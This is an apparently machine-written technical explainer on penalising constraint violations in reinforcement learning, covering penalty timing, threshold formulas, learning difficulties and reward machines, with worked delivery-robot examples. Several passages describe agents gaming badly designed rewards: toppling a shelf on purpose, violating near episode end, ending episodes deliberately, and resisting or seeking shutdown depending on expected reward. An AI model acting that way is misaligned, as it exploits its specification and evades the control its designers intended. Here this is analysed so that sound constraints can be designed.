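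Penalising only some kinds of violation is fragile when the agent can avoid those while still committing the others, or when something else makes the penalised violations rarer. It is more dependable when the penalised and unpenalised violations share a cause that the agent can neither observe nor influence separately. A designer who can detect every kind of violation has little reason to leave any unpenalised, since penalising more bad histories never undoes enforcement.

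### When to apply the penalty

Once a violation has occurred, every continuation of the history is bad, so the designer must also decide when to apply the penalty. The coverage condition adds up the penalties over the whole history, so without discounting, a collision penalty counts the same if it arrives a step or two after the last chance to brake. But it matters whether the agent is penalised once or repeatedly, and whether it can keep collecting reward after the violation.

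Suppose the robot makes ten trips a day without the camera and aims for the highest total reward. The penalty for a violation is now 20, whether it involves a person or a shelf. If every violation is penalised, a corridor trip is worth 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4, so the robot takes the long way on every trip.

If the reward function penalises only the first violation, the same penalty has the opposite effect. A violation on the first trip loses the robot 20 but lets it use the corridor on the other nine trips without further penalty. Those trips earn 10 each instead of 6, a total gain of 36, so the violation leaves the robot 16 better off. An optimal robot would therefore enter the corridor straight away. A penalty on the first violation alone would have to exceed about 49 to enforce the constraint over ten trips.

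A large enough penalty of this kind enforces a "never" constraint. But if a violation happens anyway, perhaps because the model was wrong, nothing deters the robot from hitting more people that day. The reward must also depend on whether a violation has already occurred. Bowling and colleagues note that rewards defined on whole histories generally need a memory of those histories, though here that one fact is enough.

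Penalising every violation avoids these problems, but the agent may then accept one violation now to avoid several later. Suppose the corridor is empty of people at night, so the shelf is the only risk. It still falls on one corridor trip in five, staff stand it up again each time, and each fall incurs a penalty of 25. A corridor trip is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 25 = 5 on average, or 50 over ten trips, while the long way earns 60. But if the robot can also push the shelf over into an alcove, where it stays down, doing so on the first trip incurs one penalty and removes the risk from later trips. This earns 100 − 25 = 75, so the robot topples the shelf on purpose. A penalty above 40 would prevent this.

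The trade-off is harder to judge when no safe option remains. Suppose a robot is moving too fast to stop and will hit three shelves unless it swerves into one. A penalty for every violation gives it a reason to swerve, while a penalty for only the first leaves it indifferent. Most designers would want it to swerve. If the shelves were people, some would object to a robot that deliberately hits one person to spare three. The constraint doesn't settle whether the robot should swerve, since both choices lead to bad histories.

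Another method is to end the episode at the first violation, so that the agent earns nothing afterwards. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) study this for environments with deterministic transitions and a fixed number of steps. They show that if the agent receives a low enough final reward when the episode ends early, the optimal policy is the one that solves the original constrained problem. For a plain ban, the agent doesn't need to keep a running total of violations, as it would if the constraint allowed a limited amount. Training can also be faster, because the agent never has to learn how to act after a failure. They note that the agent visits fewer states, however, which can make learning harder.

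The final reward matters because termination alone deters the agent only if it has enough future reward to lose. Suppose a violation ends the delivery robot's day with no other penalty, and the robot still receives the reward for that trip. On the last trip it has no future reward to lose, so it takes the corridor. With two trips left, taking the corridor both times is worth 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17, against 16 for taking the long way first. With three or more left, the long way is better. An optimal robot therefore behaves safely for eight trips and uses the corridor for the last two, violating the constraint on 51% of days. Adding a penalty of just over 13.3 prevents this, the same amount needed to deter a single corridor trip.

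Ending an episode when the agent violates a constraint can encourage violations if the ordinary rewards are negative. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) describes simulated motors that stop when a current or another quantity exceeds its limit. It warns that an agent with negative rewards may exceed a limit on purpose to end the episode, unless the penalty is large enough. For example, a delivery robot that loses 1 point a minute until the parcel arrives would lose 30 points on a half-hour route. If knocking over a shelf ended the episode without a penalty, the robot could lose only 1 point by doing so in the first minute.

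The same toolbox paper recommends a penalty of zero when the rewards are positive, because zero is then the worst the agent could get. This isn't always enough when outcomes are random. If the delivery robot earned nothing for a trip with a violation, the corridor would still have an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 = 7 on the last trip, more than the long way. Leike and colleagues similarly point out that if being switched off has a return of 0, an agent gains by preventing shutdown when it expects positive future reward and by seeking shutdown when it expects negative future reward.

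Some roboticists soften termination because an agent whose episodes always end at a violation never learns to recover from one. *CaT* (2024), short for "Constraints as Terminations", introduces a method for legged robots in which a violation removes all future reward with a probability that grows with the violation's severity. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) adopts the method for satellite capture, partly because it acts at the moment of the violation, so gentle behaviour elsewhere in the episode can't average out a hard impact.

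The drawback is that some violations may remain worthwhile. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) used the method in simulation to train a four-legged robot with an arm. Falling over always ended all future reward, while lesser violations, such as walking too fast, did so with a probability of at most 25%. They say that an optimal policy will usually keep committing some lesser violations. In the ten-trip delivery example, a 25% chance that a violation ends the day would let the robot use the corridor on the last seven trips instead of the last two.

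They also found a flaw in how this method combines with other penalties. The method multiplies the whole reward by the probability that the episode continues, so a violation also shrinks any penalties in that reward. Suppose a step earns 10 for the task and loses 12 for wasted energy, for a total of −2. A violation with a 25% chance of termination improves the total to −1.5, and one that is certain to end the episode improves it to 0. They fix this by making every term non-negative, for example by rewarding low energy use instead of penalising high use, so that a violation can only reduce the return. In their tests, the trained robot committed no violations of the strict kind and spent as little as a tenth of the time in the lesser violations that a robot trained without constraints did.

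### Finding the cheapest change

So far we have assumed that changing the reward has no drawback for the designer. Sometimes it does, for instance when the rewards are payments to somebody, or when the designer wants to stay close to an original reward function that took years to tune. It then makes sense to look for the smallest change that enforces the constraint.

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in Markov decision processes. The designer lists the admissible actions in each state. A policy is admissible if it takes only admissible actions in the states it visits with positive probability, whatever it would do elsewhere. The designer may raise or lower rewards, but prefers smaller changes, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares. Every deterministic policy within a fixed margin of the optimum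 must be admissible. This is stricter than requiring only optimal policies to be admissible, but because it covers only deterministic policies, it avoids the problem of small random deviations.

A sufficient reward function exists whenever there is an admissible policy. The proof builds one that gives the agent a fixed reward for each action the admissible policy takes in the states it visits, and zero for any other action. An inadmissible policy misses at least one of these rewards, so making the reward large enough puts that policy below the required margin.

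Finding the smallest sufficient change is much harder. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would give fast methods for a large family of problems widely believed to have none. They also prove that, unless that whole family has fast methods, no fast method can always come within a factor of roughly the square root of the number of state-action pairs, or about 100 when there are 10,000 pairs.

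The proof uses a puzzle called exact cover by 3-sets. The puzzle gives 3k objects and a collection of groups of three, and asks whether some k of the groups contain every object exactly once. Banihashem and colleagues turn the puzzle into a reward design problem as follows:

1. Each object becomes a state in which the agent is tempted by an inadmissible action.
2. Each group becomes a state that the agent can reach by an admissible action from any of the group's three objects.
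3. Raising the reward in a group's state by 1 makes that admissible action attractive enough from all three objects.
4. One more state has an inadmissible action that leads to a random group. This action becomes tempting if the designer raises the groups' rewards by much more than k in total.

The designer therefore wants to protect all 3k object states by raising the rewards of only k groups, at a cost of √k. This is possible if the puzzle has a solution. Otherwise, the designer must change rewards in the other states, and the construction includes so many copies of them that the cost is far larger. A fast method for finding a change with even roughly the lowest cost would therefore solve the puzzle.

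The problem is difficult because one change can affect many decisions, as the shelf penalty affected the whole corridor. This difficulty disappears when actions don't affect which state comes next. The designer can then treat each state separately, raising the reward of the best admissible action and lowering any other rewards that exceed a certain threshold. Banihashem and colleagues also give an efficient approximate method for making the agent follow one particular policy, so the hard part is choosing which admissible policy to promote.

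A designer who cares only about enforcement can avoid this difficulty by penalising every violation, however much that changes the reward function. A designer who wants small changes also has an easier problem if the only changes allowed are penalties on bad histories. The values of the safe policies are then fixed, so each violating policy gives one linear inequality in the penalties, like 0.1p + 0.2s > 4 in the delivery example. Finding the smallest penalties that satisfy all the inequalities by a given margin is a convex optimisation problem, though there may be very many inequalities. The hardness proof does not carry over to this case because its construction relies on raising rewards in states that admissible policies visit.

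Such raises can also make the agent worse at its task. In one of Banihashem and colleagues' experiments, the goal worth 50 is off limits, and two others are worth 10 and 5. Their search algorithm steers the agent to the goal worth 5 because that requires a smaller change to the rewards. This solution scores 3.82 on their measure, which combines the size of the reward change with the lost performance, so lower is better. Making the agent follow the best admissible policy scores 14.96.

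## Setting the size of the penalty

A penalty on the right histories still fails if it is too small. When a safe policy exists and the designer's model is correct, a short calculation gives how large the penalty must be to enforce the constraint. The calculation also shows why some agents need very large penalties, which can make learning harder.

### The gain from violating, divided by the probability of paying

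Suppose the agent pays a fixed penalty P at most once, and take any policy π that violates the constraint. Compared with the best safe policy, π gains V(π) − V_safe in task reward and pays P with some probability q. The coverage condition then says V(π) − qP < V_safe, or

P > (V(π) − V_safe) / q.

The penalty must exceed the task reward gained by violating the constraint, divided by the probability that the penalty applies. In the delivery example, taking the corridor earns 10 and taking the long way earns 6, so the gain is 4.

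| Accidents that carry the penalty | Probability per corridor trip | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a person or felling a shelf | 0.3 | 13.3 |
| Felling a shelf only | 0.2 | 20 |
| Hitting a person only | 0.1 | 40 |

Rare accidents need large penalties because the agent weights each penalty by its probability. If a corridor trip still gained 4 but ended in an accident only once in 10,000 trips, the penalty would have to exceed 40,000.

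The inequality must hold for every violating policy, so the threshold is the largest ratio among them. The policy with the largest ratio may not be the obvious one. On the ten-trip day when only the first violation is penalized, a robot that always uses the corridor gains 40 and is penalized with probability 0.97, which suggests a threshold of about 41. But a robot could instead try the corridor once, keep using it if it has an accident, and otherwise take the long way for the rest of the day. It gains only 14.8 but is penalized with probability 0.3, which gives the threshold of about 49 mentioned earlier.

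The largest ratio is always finite when there are finitely many deterministic policies, but it can be infinite when the agent chooses from a continuous range of actions. Suppose a robot can cut a corner by any distance x up to one metre, which gains x in task reward and hits somebody with probability x². The ratio is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks. Under a penalty P, the expected return x − Px² is highest at x = 1/(2P), so with a penalty of 100 the robot still cuts the corner by 5 millimetres. A larger penalty makes a collision less likely, but no finite penalty reduces its probability to zero.

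Discounting raises the threshold when the penalty arrives late. If the penalty comes k steps after the gain, the agent multiplies it by γᵏ, so the designer must divide the gain by γᵏ as well as by the probability. Suppose corridor accidents appear in the log ten steps after the trip. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold rises from 13.3 to about 38.

### A threshold that doesn't require listing policies

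The rule is exact, but applying it directly means comparing many policies. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that a sufficient penalty exists and give a formula for one that needs only a few facts about the environment. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment is deterministic.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The run ends when the agent fails. (If it continues, the theorem still holds with a larger threshold.)
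- Once the agent has left the viability kernel, the set of states from which it can still avoid failure for ever, it fails within T steps whatever it does.

The last assumption holds automatically in a deterministic environment with finitely many states. For time that advances in steps, any penalty above the following value enforces the constraint:

P* = [ R_lost · (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_exit − R_stay)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ

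R_lost is the highest reward per step in the lost states, which are those outside the kernel. R_exit is the highest reward for any action that doesn't lead to a kernel state, and R_stay is the lowest reward for any action that leads to one. V_min is the value of the best safe policy from the worst starting point in the kernel.

The proof has four steps.

1. A safe policy never pays the penalty, so raising the penalty leaves its value unchanged. From every state in the kernel, the agent can therefore still get at least the best safe value.
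2. An agent in a lost state collects at most R_lost per step and fails within T steps. Its return is at most R_lost · (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − γᵀP, which the designer can make as low as necessary by raising P.
3. If P exceeds P*, the most rewarding way out of the kernel is worth less than the least rewarding way to stay in it.
4. Now take any policy that leaves the kernel. A second policy copies it until just before it leaves, then switches to a safe policy. Both earn the same up to the switch, and by step 3 the second earns more afterwards. The first policy therefore can't be optimal.

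Every optimal policy is then safe and, as under the coverage condition, does the task as well as any safe policy can. Any penalty above P* works, so in theory a designer who is unsure of the threshold can choose a larger penalty.

To see the sizes involved, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let the worst safe value be 0, and let failure take up to ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives

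(6.86 + 1.11 − 0) / 0.349 ≈ 23.

With a discount factor of 0.5, it gives (2.00 + 2.00 − 0) × 1,024, or about 4,095.

The formula may give a much larger penalty than a particular environment needs, because it compares the best exit in any state with the worst safe option in any state, even if no single state offers both.

### Why short-sighted agents need huge penalties

The division by γᵀ accounts for the difference between 23 and 4,095. At a discount factor of 0.5, a penalty that arrives ten steps after the agent enters the lost states keeps only about a thousandth of its weight, while the rewards for leaving the kernel arrive immediately. The table gives the threshold for the same rewards with other failure times.

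| Discount factor | Failure within 5 steps | Within 10 steps | Within 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7.2 | 12.7 | 24.5 |
| 0.9 | 9.8 | 22.9 | 82.4 |
| 0.5 | 127 | 4,095 | 4,194,303 |

An agent that can delay an inevitable failure therefore needs a larger penalty than one that fails immediately. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earlier of two unsafe states when one leads to the other. If the designer can recognise the lost states and penalises the agent as soon as it enters one, the threshold no longer has to be divided by γᵀ. The ten-step thresholds then fall from 23 to about 8 at a discount factor of 0.9, and from 4,095 to about 4 at 0.5. The designer would penalise the braking robot when it can no longer stop in time, before it hits anyone.

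Making the agent more far-sighted can also lower the penalty needed, but only up to a point. In one of the paper's examples, a robot drives along a raised ledge, losing 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the safe end. If it drives off the other end, it gains 1 point per unit of time as it falls, then breaks. The paper measures far-sightedness by a time constant τ, the time it takes for the weight on future rewards to drop to 37%. If the fall lasts one unit of time and crossing the ledge takes five, the smallest sufficient penalty is about 6.9 at τ = 0.5 and 4.2 at τ = 1.5, but 5.4 at τ = 10. A more far-sighted robot gives more weight to the penalty, but also to the points it would lose by crossing the ledge safely.

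Raising the discount factor also has a practical drawback. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that going from 0.99 to 0.999 generally hurt the performance of four common learning algorithms on simulated robots, though three of the four did much better on a swimming task.

The task reward also affects the threshold. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When the only reward was 1 for holding the correct orbit, any positive penalty was enough. Designers often add intermediate rewards to guide learning, and two such additions changed the result:

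- A reward of 1 for being near the right distance, whatever the satellite's speed, raised the required penalty to 111. The satellite could collect this reward while moving too fast to avoid failure.
- A charge for high speed and for using the thruster raised it to 136, because it made some safe states less attractive than states where failure was inevitable.

Rewarding safe states or penalizing their loss never raises the threshold. When the threshold is very large, a designer should therefore look for task rewards that the agent can collect on its way to failure, since removing them may work better than raising the penalty.

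### What changes when outcomes are random

Massiani and colleagues prove the theorem only for deterministic environments, so it doesn't cover the corridor, where the same action may end in an accident or a clean delivery. They expect it to extend to random environments if the viability kernel is replaced by a stricter set, in which the agent can stay safe despite every disturbance. If no such set exists, risk is unavoidable, and they expect penalties to harm performance.

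For finitely many states and actions, the gain-over-probability rule gives a finite threshold as long as a safe policy exists. There are only finitely many deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone, and each one that violates the constraint incurs the penalty with positive probability, so the largest ratio of gain to probability is finite. It may still be enormous, because one of those probabilities could be tiny.

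Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a threshold in a slightly different form. Their agent stays in an unsafe state for ever once it gets there, and it pays C at every step. They assume deterministic dynamics and suppose that an agent that can no longer avoid an unsafe state reaches one within H steps. A car, for instance, only needs to look as far ahead as the time it takes to stop. Their lemma says that every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one if

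C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. The proof is a comparison of two extremes. After an unsafe action, the agent earns at most r_max for H steps and then pays C for ever. After a safe action, it can earn at least r_min for ever.

The paper's count of H is off by one. In its assumption, the count starts at the state the unsafe action leads to, but in its proof, the count starts at the action itself, one step earlier. A designer should count from the action. If the agent can last ten steps in the lost states, H is 11. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty per step must then exceed 2.19 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 2,047 at 0.5. The discounted sums of these penalties over all future steps are about 22 and 4,094, almost the same as the thresholds from *Safe Value Functions*.

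An appendix sketches an extension to random dynamics. An action counts as unsafe if, even with the best behaviour afterwards, the probability of failure is at least a chosen risk level δ. The extension assumes that after any unsafe action, failure comes within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting penalty threshold requires qγᴴ to be greater than δ. This is possible if there is a gap between the risks of safe and unsafe actions, because q can then exceed δ. The appendix remarks that q can't exceed δ, but if that were true, no discount factor below 1 would meet the requirement. Suppose δ is 0.01 and every unsafe action leads to failure within ten steps at least half the time. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty of just over 5 per step is enough.

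For a "never" constraint, where the safe alternative has no risk, the same reasoning gives a simpler threshold of (r_max − r_min)/(qγᴴ) − r_max. This is the deterministic formula with its first term divided by q, the probability that an unsafe action leads to failure. If that probability is one in ten, the threshold of 2.19 rises to about 31.

### Using the threshold with an imperfect model

Thomas and colleagues also show how to keep the guarantee when the agent has to learn how its environment works. Their model predicts a set of possible next states instead of just one, and they call it calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. The agent calculates a pessimistic value for each action by assuming that the worst state in the set will follow. If the model is calibrated, this value is never higher than the action's true value. With a large enough C, an unsafe action is worth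 less than receiving r_min at every step for ever, so an action whose pessimistic value reaches that level must be safe. If at least one action passes this test, the agent's preferred action is safe too.

The condition can fail in unfamiliar states, where a calibrated model may have to include so many possible outcomes that no action passes. The guarantee therefore applies mainly near situations where the agent has already collected data.

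They tested a practical version on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The cheetah had to keep its head off the ground, and the others had to avoid falling over. The program looked ten steps ahead, used a discount factor of 0.99, and calculated C from the highest and lowest rewards received so far. They ran it five times on each robot and compared it with four existing safe-learning methods that don't learn a model. The program earned returns similar to or higher than those of the other methods, with a fraction of their violations during training. With C set to 0, it learned about as quickly but committed more violations.

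The experiments support using a penalty with short-range prediction, but they don't test the theorem directly. The program averaged the predictions of several learned models instead of assuming the worst, because the pessimistic version explored too little. It also had some violations during training, which are hard to avoid when the agent starts without a good model. With C fixed by hand, larger values substantially reduced violations but slowed learning of the task.

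### Agents that are only nearly optimal

A nearly optimal agent may still violate the constraint occasionally, whatever the penalty, but a larger penalty limits how often. Suppose the agent's expected return is within ε of the best possible, and let v be its probability of a violation. At the threshold P*, violating brings no net gain. Every increase in the penalty beyond P* costs the agent v times that increase, so v(P − P*) can be at most ε, and

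v ≤ ε / (P − P*).

In the delivery example with both accidents penalised, P* is 13.3. An agent within 0.1 of the optimum can still violate the constraint this often:

| Penalty | Highest possible probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.0012 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |

A margin above the threshold is therefore worth having, even though it makes no difference to an optimal agent. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) proves a similar bound for limits on averages, with the Lagrange multiplier in place of P*. The multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the limit loosens. In the delivery example, the multiplier is also 13.3, because allowing one more violation per hundred trips lets the robot earn 0.133 more per trip.

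However, the bound assumes that ε stays at 0.1 as the penalty grows, which may not be true of a learning algorithm. If the algorithm's error is instead 1% of the penalty, the bound is 0.03 at a penalty of 20 and 0.012 at 100, and it never falls below 0.01. Eventually, a designer would gain more from a better learning algorithm than from a larger penalty.

The form of the penalty also matters. *CSPO* (2026) explains that smooth penalties, such as the square of the amount by which an agent exceeds a limit, usually need an infinite coefficient to match the constrained problem exactly. Suppose the delivery robot's penalty is 1,000 times the square of its violation probability. The best policy uses the corridor on about 2% of trips, because the penalty for a very small violation probability is smaller than the gain. An ordinary penalty on bad histories avoids this problem because it is proportional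 to the violation probability.

Some algorithms keep an agent partly random by adding a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, scaled by a setting called the temperature. The best policy then gives every action some probability, with better actions exponentially more likely. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that no finite penalty makes such an agent completely safe. A large enough penalty can make the probability of every unsafe action as small as the designer wants, but the penalty has to grow with the temperature. In the delivery example, a penalty of 100 makes corridor trips practically impossible at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature of 10 a robot choosing between the corridor and the long way still uses the corridor on about 7% of trips.

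The same paper proves that, in deterministic environments, the most likely action in each viable state is safe once the penalty exceeds some finite value. A designer can therefore remove this kind of randomness by training the random policy and then deploying one that always takes its most likely action, which is already common practice.

### What large penalties do to learning

These results describe which policies an agent should prefer but don't establish whether it will find them. *Safe Value Functions* warns that very large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and suggests choosing the smallest penalty that is large enough.

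Larger penalties cause trouble partly because they steepen the drop in value at the edge of the viability kernel. Many algorithms estimate future reward with a neural network called a critic. *CACTO-BIC* (2026) points out that critics can't accurately represent abrupt changes in value, so their errors tend to be larger near such edges. Those are also the places where an error is most likely to make a penalised agent violate the constraint. Large penalties can also make policy updates noisier, since a few penalised runs dominate each estimate. *CSPO* adds that this can make agents overly conservative.

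*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compares penalties of 1 and 1,000 on two simulated vehicles. Each vehicle had to follow a path designed to leave the safe area, so following it closely conflicted with safety. The paper reports results for ten trained agents per setting, each tested on 1,000 episodes.

| Vehicle and penalty | Safe episodes | Typical tracking error |
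|---|---|---|
| Wheeled vehicle, 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Wheeled vehicle, 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Quadrotor drone, 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Quadrotor drone, 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m |

The larger penalty made both vehicles much safer. It also kept more episodes safe than two algorithms designed for constraints, which kept between 30% and 70% safe. But the wheeled vehicle's tracking error doubled. Safety alone doesn't explain this, because another method in the same experiment, which blocks unsafe actions, was safe in every episode with an error of 0.53 metres. A penalty of 1,000 doesn't change which safe policy is best, so the extra error suggests that the agent failed to find that policy. On the drone, the difference in error between the two penalties was small compared with the variation between training runs. Yun and colleagues had given the penalised drone agents a head start to avoid poor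 exploration, so the result may understate the difficulty of learning from scratch.

Exploration can fail more completely if an agent meets the penalty before it discovers the reward. In *Trajectory First* (2025), a simulated robot had to press a button. When the penalty for collisions was greatly increased, a standard method for learning several different policies produced policies that avoided touching anything and earned returns close to zero. A second method first found movements that pressed the button and started learning from those. Its returns fell somewhat, but all of its policies still solved the task.

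Even a small penalty can have this effect. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested agents that had to find an invisible path across a grid. Stepping off the path sent the agent back to the start, and completing it earned a reward of 1. Without a penalty, six kinds of neural network succeeded in 6% to 20% of tests. A penalty of 1/128 was then added for each step off the path. An agent that knew the path would never incur this penalty, so the best policy didn't change, but all six networks' success rates fell to zero over ten training runs each. A bonus for visiting new places restored learning in the five networks with memory, and two of them then succeeded in more than half of their tests.

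This penalty discouraged the mistakes an agent had to make in order to learn. A penalty on uninformative mistakes can instead increase exploration. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) trained two copies of a language-model agent to find objects in a text environment. One copy lost 1/40 of the success reward for each invalid action. It repeated itself less and explored more of the environment than the other copy, and after about 50 training steps it began to succeed more often. So whether a penalty hurts exploration depends on what it discourages as well as on its size.

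A penalty also works better when the agent can find a rewarding alternative. *RLVP* warns that an agent trained on penalties alone may learn to do nothing, and recommends keeping the reward for completing the task as the main learning signal. Its most reliable method combines penalties with credit for required actions and a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour, then gradually phases out the extra signals. For the delivery robot, this could mean demonstrating the long way before penalising accidents in the corridor.

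Finding a good penalty by trial and error can take a lot of computation. *Position* (2025), which argues for explicit constraints in place of fixed penalties, notes that each trial is a full training run and that a coefficient suited to one problem rarely suits another. In its example, making a neural network use half of its connections took five successive adjustments. A "never" constraint is easier in one respect, because every penalty above the threshold has the same optimal policies, so the designer doesn't need to find an exact value. The designer can start a moderate margin above the calculated threshold and raise the penalty only if the trained agent still violates the constraint.

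## Constraints that one-step rewards cannot express

The previous two sections assumed that the designer can penalize any bad history. But most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest state, action and next state. Many recent papers on safe reinforcement learning write the constraint the same way. For example, *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both require certain functions of the current state to stay at or below zero. This works for "never hit a person", because a collision shows up in the state where it happens. It doesn't work when an earlier event determines whether an act is harmless or forbidden.

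To check whether a Markov reward can express a constraint, the designer looks for two histories that end with the same state, action and next state, where the last step violates the constraint in only one of them. If such a pair exists, the reward can't penalise the violation without also penalising the harmless step, because it gives both steps the same reward.

### A clean room and a contaminated store

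Suppose the delivery robot's building has a clean room and a contaminated store, and the robot must never enter the clean room after visiting the store. It makes two trips a day. Each trip starts at the depot with one parcel, which is equally likely to be for either room. The robot reads the label and either delivers the parcel for a reward of 10 or leaves it behind for a reward of 0. The state consists of the trip number and the label.

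On the second trip, the robot delivers a parcel to the clean room. This breaks the rule if its first parcel went to the store, but not if that parcel also went to the clean room. The state and action are the same in both cases.

A robot that delivers everything earns a reward of 20 a day and breaks the rule on one day in four. The best safe policy leaves a parcel behind only on those days and earns 17.5 on average. A Markov reward can enforce the rule, but it also prevents some safe deliveries. The designer can penalize either every second-trip delivery to the clean room or every first-trip delivery to the store by more than 10. With either penalty, the robot leaves a parcel behind on half of all days and earns 15 on average.

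The designer can fix this by adding one bit to the state that records whether the robot has visited the store today, then penalizing entry to the clean room only when the bit is 1. Any penalty above 10 enforces the rule, and the robot earns the full 17.5.

The robot needs access to this bit too. Suppose the reward function uses the bit but the robot chooses its actions from the trip number and label alone. With a penalty of 15, delivering everything is worth 20 − 0.25 × 15 = 16.25, which is more than the 15 it could earn safely, so the robot breaks the rule. A penalty above 20 makes it safe, but that is double the penalty needed when the robot can see the bit, and the robot earns only 15, less than it would with the bit.

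### Reward machines

The simplest reward with finite memory stores a single bit. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general form. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states, including a starting state. At each step, a labelling function identifies which relevant events happened, such as "entered the store". These events and the machine's current state determine its next state. Each state has its own Markov reward function.

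In one example, a robot in an office earns a reward for bringing coffee to a desk without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine starts in one state and moves to another when the robot picks up the coffee. Reaching the desk earns a reward only in the second state. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode without a reward.

Machines can also have loops. Suppose the delivery robot's building gets a washing station, and a washed robot may enter the clean room again. Two machine states are still enough:

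| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontaminated | Enters the store | Contaminated | 0 |
| Uncontaminated | Enters the clean room | Uncontaminated | 0 |
| Contaminated | Washes | Uncontaminated | 0 |
| Contaminated | Enters the clean room | Contaminated | 15 |

To turn this into an ordinary MDP, the designer pairs each environment state s with each machine state u. One step of the combined process, called the product, works like this:

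1. The agent observes the pair (s, u) and chooses an action a.
2. The environment moves to s′ with its usual probability p(s′ | s, a), which doesn't depend on u.
3. The labelling function reports the events in the step from s to s′.
4. The machine moves from u to the state u′ that these events determine, so the new pair is (s′, u′).
5. The agent receives the reward that the machine assigns to this step in state u.

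The probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) is therefore p(s′ | s, a) if u′ is the machine state that the events determine, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the robot delivers its first parcel to the store, the machine moves to "contaminated". If the robot then delivers the next parcel to the clean room without washing, it receives a reward of 10 − 15 = −5.

Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that every policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original problem. The reward depends on history in the original environment but is Markov in the product, so the penalty thresholds and standard learning algorithms apply to the product. According to *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023), the optimal policies for discounted rewards depend only on the current pair, so an agent in the original environment needs only a finite memory. Before reward machines, *Rewarding Behaviors*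 gave an algorithm that automatically builds an equivalent MDP from a suitable formal description of a history-dependent reward.

A machine with finitely many states can't express every constraint. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that it can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe, which rules out unlimited counting. A few states are enough for "Visit the store at most three times". But "Never visit the store more times than you have washed" requires a running count that can grow without limit if the robot runs forever, so no finite machine can express it. If the robot makes only ten trips, the count has a limit and a finite machine is enough.

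Reward machines can also make learning safer. A robot that never commits a violation would normally never experience the penalty for it. But if the learning algorithm has access to the machine, it can work out what each step would have earned in every machine state. When an uncontaminated robot enters the clean room and earns 10, the algorithm also records that a contaminated robot would have received −5, so the robot can learn to avoid the violation without ever committing it. Toro Icarte and colleagues, who call these records counterfactual experiences, introduced the method to speed up learning. They prove that its simplest form, which stores a separate value for each action in each pair of environment state and machine state, converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

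Sometimes people can recognise unsafe behaviour but can't define it, so nobody can write the machine down. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, instead train a neural network on trajectories labelled safe or unsafe. The network carries a summary of the history from step to step and estimates the probability that each step is safe. It multiplies these probabilities together, so one clearly unsafe step is enough to mark the whole trajectory unsafe. The agent receives the same summary as part of its state. When they withheld the summary, the agent couldn't fully comply with the constraint, the same problem the robot had without the bit. The quality of the learned summary is limited by the labelled examples, and the method aims for a chosen proportion of safe trajectories, not zero violations.

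*Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that instead learns a finite machine from experience and uses it as the agent's memory. In three environments where the agent sees only part of the state, the method did significantly better than several methods that use neural networks as memory. A designer can also read a small machine and check what it stores.

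### Choices that depend on each other

The best-known example of a task that no Markov reward can express comes from Abel and colleagues. It has two states and two actions, and the only acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. Bowling and colleagues call this the entailment type of counterexample.

Suppose a robot shuttles between a depot and a desk, and can take a north or a south corridor in each direction. To keep traffic moving, it must never return by the corridor it took on the way out. Of the four policies that always make the same choice in the same place, only the two that go out by one corridor and back by the other are acceptable.

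A Markov reward assigns separate amounts to the outward and return journeys, so the value of a policy is the sum of an outward part and a return part. Write V(NS) for the value of going out by the north corridor and back by the south, and so on. Both sides of the following equation contain each possible journey once:

V(NS) + V(SN) = V(NN) + V(SS)

If both acceptable policies are optimal, the left side is twice the highest possible value. The right side equals the left, so both unacceptable policies are optimal too. The looser standard, which lets acceptable policies earn different amounts, can't be met either, because if each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the left side would be larger than the right.

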